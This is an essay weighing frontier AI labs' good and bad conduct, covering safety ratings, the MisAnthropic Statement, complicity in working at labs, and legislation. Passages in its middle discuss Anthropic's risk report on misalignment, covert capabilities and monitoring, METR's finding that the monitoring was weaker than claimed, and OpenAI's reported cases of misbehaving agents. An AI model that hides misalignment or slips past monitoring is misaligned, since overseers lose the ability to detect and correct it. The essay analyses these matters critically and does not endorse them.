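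Google DeepMind's best-known lapse of this kind was its late documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, which describes a model's testing and limitations, until about three weeks later. The first version was six pages long, and critics found little in it about dangerous capabilities. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on important new models, and had made further promises about openness at the Seoul summit in 2024. It replied that the March release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company said it was keeping.

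The word "experimental" is a poor excuse, because ordinary people could already use the model, and a promise to document releases means little if a company can delay keeping it by choosing a label. The lapse was probably also unnecessary, since Google could easily have published a summary on release day if it had finished its safety tests. If it hadn't, releasing the model before finishing them was a bigger problem than the late documentation. Still, three weeks is a short delay and nobody has shown that it led to any harm, so it deserves criticism but not much more. It would be more serious if it became a habit, because outsiders would then have to judge each model after millions of people had started using it.

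### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, a short denunciation of the company. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even as it warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The National quotes them as concluding that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

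At least 80 people had signed, including some with opposing views on AI. Exame lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Soares signed, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which wants to slow AI down. Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who want to speed it up, also signed, along with Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories disagree about almost everything except the contradiction between Anthropic's talk of safety and its pursuit of more powerful systems.

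This makes it unlikely that the statement is mainly about net effect. Soares expects nobody to survive superintelligence, whichever company builds it, while Verdon thinks AI should advance faster. They couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI is good or bad, or how large it is, but they can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation. Hendrycks's own argument was also about reputation. He said that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

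The statement's wording is imprecise. "Not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic's work is dangerous, which Anthropic largely admits, or that it is no safer than its rivals, which the signatories don't try to show. "Reckless" suggests that the company takes unjustified risks, but whether the risks are justified depends partly on what would happen without Anthropic. A reader could easily take the statement for a verdict on Anthropic's total effect, although it doesn't compare the world with and without the company.

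The charge has decent evidence if it is read as one about reputation. The withdrawn commitment to pause supports the complaint about pledges. On racing, Tegmark said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems but boast to prospective investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". Anthropic's stock market prospectus supports his point. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*, the company told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. However, anyone can read a prospectus, so this is better evidence that Anthropic is doing what it warns against than that it is hiding it.

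Critics of the statement included the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought it was too strong. Babuschkin's signature raises the question of who would benefit if investors lost confidence in Anthropic, and nobody has said who wrote the text. The signatories did not ask investors to do anything in particular. The charge about regulation also omits evidence in Anthropic's favour, such as its support for SB 53. Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but would not sign for fear of damaging their relationships or funding. Outsiders can't check this, and some of those organisations may also have had doubts about the wording.

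Anthropic has recruited staff, won customers and gained influence in Washington partly because people believe it is the careful company, so it has more to answer for when that belief is wrong. Few people work for xAI or buy its products for that reason. If the statement is about reputation, this difference weakens the objection that it is unfair to single out Anthropic when OpenAI broke a more specific promise and xAI does less about safety. The objection would be strong if the statement were about net effect.

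Anthropic could answer much of the charge by telling recruits and investors that it is racing, that it will probably not stop alone, and that it thinks this is still better than leaving the race to others. Much of this is already in Amodei's essays, but less of it is in the company's statement to City AM, where a spokesperson said that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, but it compares Anthropic with other companies that are racing, so a reader who is worried about the race learns very little from it.

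## How do outsiders weigh a lab's good and bad conduct, and where do they go wrong?

Few people have time to read AI labs' risk reports or trace the history of their promises, so most rely on someone else's summary. The best-known summary is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies. The institute published the fourth edition in July.

### What goes into a grade

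The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

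| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

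The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The existential safety domain covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as people. Someone who fears extinction would care most about this domain, but it counts for only a sixth of the overall score. Anthropic's D+ in it is worth less than 1.7 points, so an F would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.3, to about 2.4, and it would still have come first, ahead of OpenAI.

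Averaging can also obscure a single grave charge. This edition adds an indicator for military use, and reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Future of Life Institute notes that when reporters pressed Amodei about such a strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Military use is one of nine indicators in its domain, so if reviewers weighted them equally, it would account for one fifty-fourth of a company's overall grade.

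Broken or withdrawn promises can also fail to show up in a lab's overall grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework got the best grade of the nine companies' because reviewers found it the most detailed. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after the retreat.

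None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company speeds up AI, or what would have happened without that company. This matters because a lab can take more care than all its rivals and still make the race worse by being in it. Several reviewers wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement, but they could reflect this in their scores only by marking down a domain that is mostly about something else. Mistral, which came last, may well add less to the risk of catastrophe than Anthropic, which came first, because Mistral's models are further from the frontier and don't push competitors to move faster.

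The index sets out to assess how responsibly companies behave, so that isn't a flaw in it. Readers go wrong when they take "best of nine" to mean "good for the world". One reviewer warned of a related abuse, in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates something narrower, which is how well each company's published safety framework identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. In July 2025, a year before its latest update, it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than weak. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first, but their ratings are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators in the section of its own rating that covers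 frameworks. SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind shows how much depends on what a rater chooses to measure. Its scores also don't measure whether a company follows its framework.

### Low risk without good precautions

Outsiders can also go wrong by inferring good conduct from a good outcome. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. It divides its argument about misalignment into several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing), that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's tests, and that monitoring and security would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment.

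Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

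If METR is right, Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they aren't yet capable enough to do serious harm, and the company's capability work is steadily removing that protection. Safety that depends on limited capabilities is little evidence of how well Anthropic will cope with the next few generations of models.

METR's other reviews are similar. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A lab can reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, and it would be unwise to rely on that reasoning when the risk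 is harder to judge.

However, METR could criticise the August report in such detail only because Anthropic had written one and shared the internal version. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its checks didn't lead them to change any of their conclusions. So the October review is evidence of both openness and inadequate preparation. Quoting only the agreement about low risk makes Anthropic look better prepared than it was, while quoting only "far from adequate" gives the impression that METR thought the models were about to cause a disaster.

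### How people balance good deeds against bad ones

*Letting People Off the Hook* (Daniel Effron and Benoît Monin, 2010) tested whether people excuse wrongdoing by someone who has previously done good. In a pilot study, earlier good deeds made participants more forgiving. The next experiment varied whether the good deed and the wrong were in the same area. Participants were more willing to excuse sexual harassment by someone who had fought teenage drug use, but not by someone who had fought sexual harassment, because that person looked like a hypocrite.

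A further experiment added ambiguous wrongs, such as behaviour that might or might not count as harassment. Participants were somewhat more lenient about these when the person had done good deeds, whether in the same field or an unrelated one. Good deeds in an unrelated field didn't change what participants thought had happened. But if the person had worked against harassment, participants were less inclined to see the behaviour as harassment.

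This may explain some of the disagreement over whether Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause was a betrayal or a sensible revision. People who already admire the company's safety work may see a different act than its critics do. The experiments predict the opposite pattern for blatant wrongs. If a lab were caught lying about safety, its safety research should do little to soften people's judgment, and giving money to hospitals might do more. That would be a strange way to assess risk, since safety research at least addresses the danger and hospital donations do not.

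In *Principles of Moral Accounting* (2021), Samuel Johnson and Jaye Ahn report nine studies of how people balance good acts against harmful ones. They found that good acts only partly offset bad ones, and that the size of the good act made little difference. A good act counted for more if it came after the harm or addressed a similar harm. These patterns fit neither a simple sum of consequences nor a fixed rule against certain acts. Johnson and Ahn found that participants were largely judging what kind of person would behave that way.

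The two papers seem to disagree about whether good works in the same field help, but the order of events may reconcile them. Someone who campaigns against a wrong and then commits it looks insincere, while someone who commits it first seems to be making amends by campaigning. Anthropic built its reputation for safety first, so later lapses look hypocritical. OpenAI published its 19 cases of misbehaving agents after the incidents, which looks more like making amends. Observers could therefore judge the two companies differently for similar mixtures of good and bad conduct.

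Judging a lab's character is a reasonable way to decide whether to trust its next promise, but a poor way to estimate its net effect, which depends on how much good or harm each action does. If observers give a lab scarcely more credit for a law that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points than for a helpful research paper, they will badly misjudge the total.

These findings should be applied to labs with caution. Participants in such experiments typically read short descriptions of individuals and take the facts as given. People judging a lab have to consider thousands of employees, disputed facts and a possible catastrophe, and many made up their minds years ago. The experiments suggest mistakes to look for, but can't show that any particular critic or admirer of Anthropic is making them.

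Matthew Kotchen and Jon Jungbien Moon (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, examined 15 years of data on nearly 3,000 publicly traded companies. They found that companies that did more harm later did more good, especially in industries whose harms attract a lot of public attention. For community relations, the environment and human rights, companies tended to do good in the same area as the harm. But when the harm concerned corporate governance, they mostly did good in other areas instead of reforming their governance.

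If labs behave like these companies, a long list of good works isn't evidence that a lab does little harm, and might even be a reason to look for harm. Anthropic fits the pattern less well than most companies, since its founders planned to do safety research before the company had harmed anyone. The finding about governance is more worrying for raters. A company whose leaders can overrule their own safety advisers could raise its average in the AI Safety Index by publishing more documents. The Future of Life Institute tells OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, but a reader who looks only at the overall grade won't see that.

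### Blame for getting involved

In a 2015 essay, the blogger Jai Dhyani described what he called the Copenhagen interpretation of ethics, in which anyone who notices a problem or tries to do something about it can be blamed for it, even if they make things better. The name is a joke about a theory in physics in which observing a particle changes it. One of his examples is a New York City programme to prevent homelessness, which had too few places for everyone who applied. To study whether the programme worked, the city tracked some of the people it had turned away. Critics were outraged at the city for experimenting on people in need, but nobody complained about other cities that gave such people nothing.

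In *Asymmetric Justice* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz objects to moral scorekeeping in which people lose points for every bad effect they cause, intended or not, but gain points for good effects only under much stricter conditions. Almost any ambitious project has some bad effects, so people who do a great deal end up with terrible scores. The safest course under this system is to do little and to avoid learning about problems one might then be blamed for.

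An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) suggests that people judge harmful and helpful side effects differently. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money and says he doesn't care at all how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

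This is partly reasonable, because it is bad not to care about doing harm, and nobody deserves praise for a benefit they didn't care about. But anyone estimating a lab's net effect has to count good and bad side effects in full. If ChatGPT brought dangerous AI nearer and also alerted governments to the danger, both effects count, whatever OpenAI intended.

Anthropic's defenders can fairly complain that the company gets detailed criticism of its risk reports because it publishes them, while companies that publish nothing avoid that scrutiny. If each disclosure produces a bad headline and silence produces none, companies have a reason to stay silent. OpenAI faces the same problem with its lists of misbehaving agents.

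Ratings can correct for this asymmetry if they grade every company by the same standard. The AI Safety Index has ten indicators for information sharing and fails companies that offer no evidence. The companies that engage most with the danger get its best grades, which is nearly the reverse of what Dhyani's idea would predict. The asymmetry is stronger in public argument, where a statement like the MisAnthropic Statement can single out one company.

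Dhyani's argument, however, applies to someone who comes across a danger and reduces it slightly. New York did not make anybody homeless, but a frontier lab builds the systems it warns about. The argument can be used to excuse Anthropic for publishing an incomplete risk report, because the report leaves people better informed, but not for training the model that made the report necessary.

Critics also reply that a lab which claims higher standards invites people to hold it to them. Research on hypocrisy gives this some support. Jillian Jordan and colleagues found in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites largely because condemning a wrong falsely signals that one doesn't commit it. People largely did not hold hypocrisy against those who admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned. A lab can likewise reduce the charge of hypocrisy by admitting that it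 is taking part in the race it warns about.

But such an admission makes nobody safer. Critics can fairly hold Anthropic to its own words, but that doesn't show that it does more harm than companies that promised less, because a model is no less dangerous when its maker has made no promises about it.

A blogger called awestover, who now regrets being too critical of Anthropic, used to complain that Amodei put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 25% and was building it anyway. Awestover still wants people's actions to match their beliefs, but thinks true beliefs with inconsistent actions are better than false beliefs. Someone punished for the inconsistency can escape punishment by giving up the true belief. For example, an executive could avoid the charge of hypocrisy by announcing that AI is perfectly safe.

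This is a good reason not to be harder on people for admitting the danger, but it isn't a reason for critics to go easy on what those people do. Critics can welcome Amodei's estimate and still oppose the next training run. Amodei seems to accept this. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, he says something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism "basically every day".

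### Who has a stake in the verdict?

The people who know most about a lab often have a stake in its reputation. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions that the company had completed a very large stock market listing by late November. An employee who concludes that the next model is too dangerous to release may be arguing for a decision that would reduce their own savings.

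When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, one of his readers thought that someone helping to shape Claude's character should refuse equity as a basic precaution. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for a decision as large as dropping out of the race. But he planned to accept the shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security and freedom, and said he might give them up later.

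Another employee said their friends, status and job security affected their judgement far more than the value of their shares did. A reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both could be right. If like-minded colleagues influence people more than money does, refusing equity removes only the smaller influence, though it is the one outsiders can most easily check.

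Outside reviewers have conflicts of interest too. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that they give it access to their models and free use of them. METR can't do its work without this access, and for now each company decides how much to allow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot study at four companies, acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships affected the process.

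Evaluators may also have personal ties to the labs they study. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of METR's study of AI research at Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. No METR employee held Anthropic equity at the time, but some had close friends at AI companies.

METR's reviews show that it will publish conclusions Anthropic dislikes. Its dependence on Anthropic more clearly limits how well others can check those conclusions. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers have to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

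Critics of the labs also have commitments that may affect their judgment. Sneha Revanur, who helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, is the president of Encode, where Nathan Calvin also works. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, signed the MisAnthropic Statement. People who campaign against the AI race may be inclined to mark all the companies down, so the low absolute grades are a little less persuasive. But these commitments make Anthropic's first place more persuasive, because the institute had no obvious reason to favour it.

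### Does Anthropic's money discourage criticism?

Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could spread these conflicts much more widely. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to an employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity.

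A pledge like this reduces a founder's selfish reason to protect the share price but adds an unselfish one. Suppose a founder has $10 billion in shares, and a long pause would cut their value by a tenth. The founder would lose $200 million personally, while charities would lose $800 million. A founder who sincerely wants to help people might find the charities' loss harder to accept than their own.

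The Center for AI Safety claims that dependence on Anthropic's money discourages organisations from criticising the company. Its evidence, which can't be checked, is Hendrycks's account of the groups that would not sign the MisAnthropic Statement.

The record doesn't support the strongest form of the claim, that such money silences the field. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has been a major funder of the organisation behind LessWrong, and that organisation's head exposed Anthropic's gag clauses. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. The center later published the harshest attack on Anthropic so far. Samin and many others have criticised Anthropic at length on LessWrong.

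But these examples can't rule out a weaker form of the claim, because they wouldn't include critics who kept quiet. Early investors also differ from Anthropic's founders and staff as donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz made their fortunes elsewhere and have other reasons to give, whereas the founders might reasonably dislike paying people to attack their life's work. Much of the money from founders and staff has yet to arrive, since employees had few chances to sell shares before the listing. Organisations that criticised Anthropic freely in 2025 may find it harder once a third of their budget comes from its staff.

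A fair test would compare how often groups criticise Anthropic before and after they receive such money, and whether critics lose grants that similar groups keep. Nobody appears to have published one. For now, the claim is a plausible warning about the next few years but largely unproven about the past. Even so, outsiders learn very little about what a group thinks of Anthropic from its silence if it depends on the company's donors. Public criticism from such a group deserves extra weight because the group is risking its own funding.

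## May one work for, fund, praise or oppose a lab that both helps and harms?

Most people who deal with a frontier lab have to decide whether to take a job there, buy its shares, back a bill it supports or join a protest outside its office. They never have to decide whether the world would be better without the lab, so what matters is the difference their own choice would make. A job may be worth taking even at a lab that does harm overall, and a lab that does good overall may still lobby for a bad law.

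### Taking a job

Carlsmith thought Anthropic did more good than harm, but he wrote that his decision to join didn't depend on this, because he judges such a choice by the effect of the person's own work. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he thinks they are right to be there.

He also gives the main reason for caution. As a first approximation, new employees should expect to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so people who join a harmful organisation should expect to do harm. He thinks someone's particular work can outweigh this, but they have to make that case for their own job and allow for their own bias.

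Suppose a lab of 1,000 people does 1,000 units of harm a year, so an average new employee adds about one. An alignment researcher joins and completes a project that does three units of good and that nobody else would have done. Even if she strengthens the lab as much as the average employee, by helping it recruit and look responsible, she does two units of good on balance. But if she could have done four units of good at METR, she should have worked there instead.

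One reader objected that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the company, perhaps by lobbying for an international treaty. That is somewhat unfair, because he does discuss working outside the labs to slow AI down. He argues that a slowdown is worth more if somebody uses the time to learn how to make AI safe, and that labs can help bring one about by sharing evidence of danger. But he keeps his reasoning about his own alternatives private, so readers can't check how he weighed them against working for the company, which is the most important comparison.

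Carlsmith tried to limit what people would infer from his joining Anthropic. He published some of his disagreements with the company, including that he worries more about misalignment than its typical employee and might have pushed harder for regulation. He also agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and said he would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

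Carlsmith's argument supports people whose work has a different aim from the rest of the company's. It gives much less support to someone who trains more capable models, because that work adds to what makes the company dangerous. In his 2025 note to *Anthropic employees*, Samin says that dozens of people do capability work at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. He thinks they are mistaken and should stop, but has no strong view on whether people should do alignment work there. Carlsmith and Samin disagree about Anthropic's net effect, but their advice about jobs is fairly similar. That advice is hard to follow because safety and capability research are so entangled.

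Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause on all frontier AI, argues in *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed") that it is evil for anyone to try to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus on safety and the public's consent. She considers Anthropic the most insidious of the AI companies because its good name makes people reluctant to oppose the industry. She also thinks idealistic young people felt free to do capability work because of the idea that safety research requires building frontier AI.

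Elmore offers no evidence of how many people Anthropic's reputation has kept from opposing the industry, and statements by Anthropic's staff have given campaigners some of their best material. She is more persuasive when she complains that Anthropic's defenders compare the company only with a worse one that might replace it, and leave out what Anthropic could do to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Employees can make the same mistake if they compare themselves only with the less careful engineer who would take their job.

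In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging lab employees who put safety first to leave. He declines to judge those who stay and grants that they have information and resources the public lacks, but he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. Bengio has a stake in this because he wants recruits for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so people who leave a lab can still work on AI safety.

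Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts there will be enough political will to slow AI down while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is moving. Evan Hubinger, who had managed him, stayed. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) reports Hubinger's view that Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Both men seem to think the danger is grave, and each may be right about where he can do most to reduce it.

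People who stay at a lab to influence it can also stop trying. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. That work may still be useful, but it is different from trying to change the company's course and needs a different justification.

### Three degrees of complicity

Some people would refuse a job at a lab even if they could do good there, because they don't want to share responsibility for what it does. Lepora and Goodin, a doctor and a philosopher, define complicity as a contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out their account of how much blame it deserves as a formula:

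blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and know both that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential a person's part is, how close it is to the wrong and whether anyone can reverse it. Shared purpose is how far the person wants what the wrongdoer wants. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but deserves no blame, because the teller does not act voluntarily and so has no responsibility. Someone who helps willingly and knowingly deserves blame even if they privately hope the robbery fails.

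Suppose the lab does wrong by racing recklessly to build superintelligence. The three people below all chose their jobs freely and know the danger, so they differ mainly in their contribution and purpose.

| Role | Contribution to the race | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer | Large and direct, and hard to undo once rivals respond | Often strong, if the engineer wants the lab to get there first |
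| Alignment researcher at the lab | Smaller and mixed, since the work reduces danger but may help the lab sell and recruit | Partial, if the researcher wants the system to be safe but would rather nobody built it yet |
| Outside evaluator | Usually small, though a favourable report may reassure customers and regulators | Little or none |

The engineer may be more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who contribute to a wrong from those who commit it jointly, according to a review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs*. A senior engineer who helps decide what to train and when to release it comes close to committing the wrong jointly, while a junior engineer who maintains the software does not.

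The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation. As Reagle writes it, the blame for sharing a wrongdoer's purpose doesn't depend on how bad the wrong is, so wanting a wrongdoer to succeed would add as much blame for a parking offence as for a massacre. The formula also assumes that the lab is doing wrong, which many employees dispute. And people can be complicit in one of a lab's wrongs but not another. The engineer had no part in Anthropic's gag clauses, unlike the lawyer who drafted them. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* mentions that Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over military use of AI, including "killer drones", which is an objection to a particular use and not necessarily to the whole company.

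*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) argues that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself but may be the right choice if there is no other way to achieve some greater good. An alignment researcher can use that argument to justify working at such a lab if the research requires access to unreleased models, but not if they could do the same work at METR.

### Putting money in

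Someone who replied to Samin argued that a company putting similar effort into safety and capabilities would speed up safety more, which was a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. By this person's figures, the world spent $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, so an extra billion dollars for each would multiply safety spending by eleven and increase capability spending by only half a per cent. Even a company that spent a hundred times as much on capabilities as on safety would increase safety spending by the larger percentage.

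But comparing percentages is misleading. A small field can double in size and still not solve its hardest problem, while a 5% increase in capability spending probably brings the danger closer. Another participant objected that alignment researchers had worked for 22 years without a breakthrough the whole field recognised, and that money can do little to speed up insights that depend on earlier ones. The first replied that capability research had also stalled for decades before it took off. That is a fair reason not to give up on alignment research, but people can fund it directly without also funding capability work, so the argument for investing in a lab has to rest on something only a frontier company can do.

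Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, most buyers pay another investor rather than the company. A small purchase therefore does little to speed up AI, but it gives the buyer a reason to hope that nobody slows the company down.

### Two camps, or more?

Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* sorts the community into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should be racing to build it. In 2023, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis joined people from both camps in signing a statement that AI might cause human extinction. In 2025, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies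 to sign, and none did.

He thinks the division predicts what people want from governments. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for new medicines, which nobody may sell until independent experts approve them.

Several people who replied disliked the division. One feared that naming the camps would harden them and make it more difficult to hold views in between. Others pointed out that Camp B includes both people who never want superintelligence and people who want to wait until it is safe, though defenders answered that both groups want the same thing for now. Someone proposed a third group, who are unsure whether it is more feasible to stop the race or to make its outcome safe, and who want both efforts funded. Another participant called that position "fake" and claimed, without evidence, that most people who profess it really support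 racing. One person who replied does hold that position. They work on making Camp A's systems less deadly because they think Camp B will probably fail, but they also help Camp B.

An OpenAI employee gave a different reason for not signing, writing that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is and that a ban might drive companies and countries to develop AI in secret. People can hold that view without wanting to race to develop AI.

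The camps help expose a disagreement that people can miss when both sides use the word "safety". A group that wants to stop superintelligence should know that a lab's safety team may be helping to build it. But the camps are a poor guide to individuals. Carlsmith, for example, has a Camp A employer and largely Camp B beliefs. Amodei is hard to place too, because he wants binding rules but opposes a pause. Tegmark himself says that company money doesn't neatly predict which camp someone belongs to. One person at a leading company told him they would have signed the 2025 statement if they hadn't feared for their career. Tegmark suggested that such people promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues do.

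### Opposing people without making enemies of them

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, worries about how people conduct these disputes. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, he distinguishes conflict, in which the parties may still look for a solution that suits both, from enmity, in which they have given up on finding one. He argues that telling people two groups want to destroy each other can help make it true, because each side then expects an attack and prepares its own. This could end in catastrophe if the groups are governments, AI companies or perhaps AI systems.

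Critch's example is a public message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the leaders of AI companies would throw him away "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch thinks this is untrue, and that even someone who believed it should think about where and how often to repeat it. The remark does less damage in a private conversation than in a post that thousands of people read.

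Some readers replied that one side can already be hostile, and that if a company is working against people who still trust it, warning them may protect them. Others feared that such caution would distort the truth. Governments plan summits on the assumption that the heads of rival labs can work together, so they need to know if Altman and Amodei can't stand each other. One reader compared the labs to a mad scientist who experiments on people without their consent, and said that nobody should seek a mutually beneficial arrangement with him.

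Critch describes a way that harsh words could lead to disaster but doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his warning can't show that critics should be quieter, though it gives them a reason to be careful about what they attack. Another participant suggested saying that people are doing something terrible without saying that they are the kind of people who do terrible things, since those who believe they are beyond persuasion may act that way. That advice is compatible with Alfour's account of enmity, which requires a lasting clash of interests but no hatred, but it is harder to reconcile with Elmore's division of the world into good guys and bad guys. Critch's warning also applies to the labs, whose leaders often justify racing by saying that their rivals can't be trusted.

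Ngo proposes choosing whom to work for, fund and associate with by whether they will talk honestly in public about past mistakes. He applies this to himself, recalling with horror that fear of alienating OpenAI once led him to downvote a post criticising AI companies. He also faults Christiano for not criticising OpenAI publicly while working there. This test is easier to apply than an estimate of net effect, because anyone can read what a person has said about their past decisions. However, candour is a good reason to keep talking to people but a weaker reason to give them money or power, because they may admit a mistake only after somebody else has exposed it, and a candid lab can go on racing.

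### Three bills

Anthropic's record on legislation suggests that safety groups should decide whether to work with it one bill at a time.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Safety groups wanted the state to be able to enforce these rules before a disaster. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power, arguing that it was too early to write detailed rules for models nobody had built yet. A lab employee who replied to Samin supported the bill but shared some of this concern. They wanted a law requiring every developer to have a safety policy, but thought it would be a serious mistake to fix its contents using the ideas of 2023.

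After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. The governor vetoed it.

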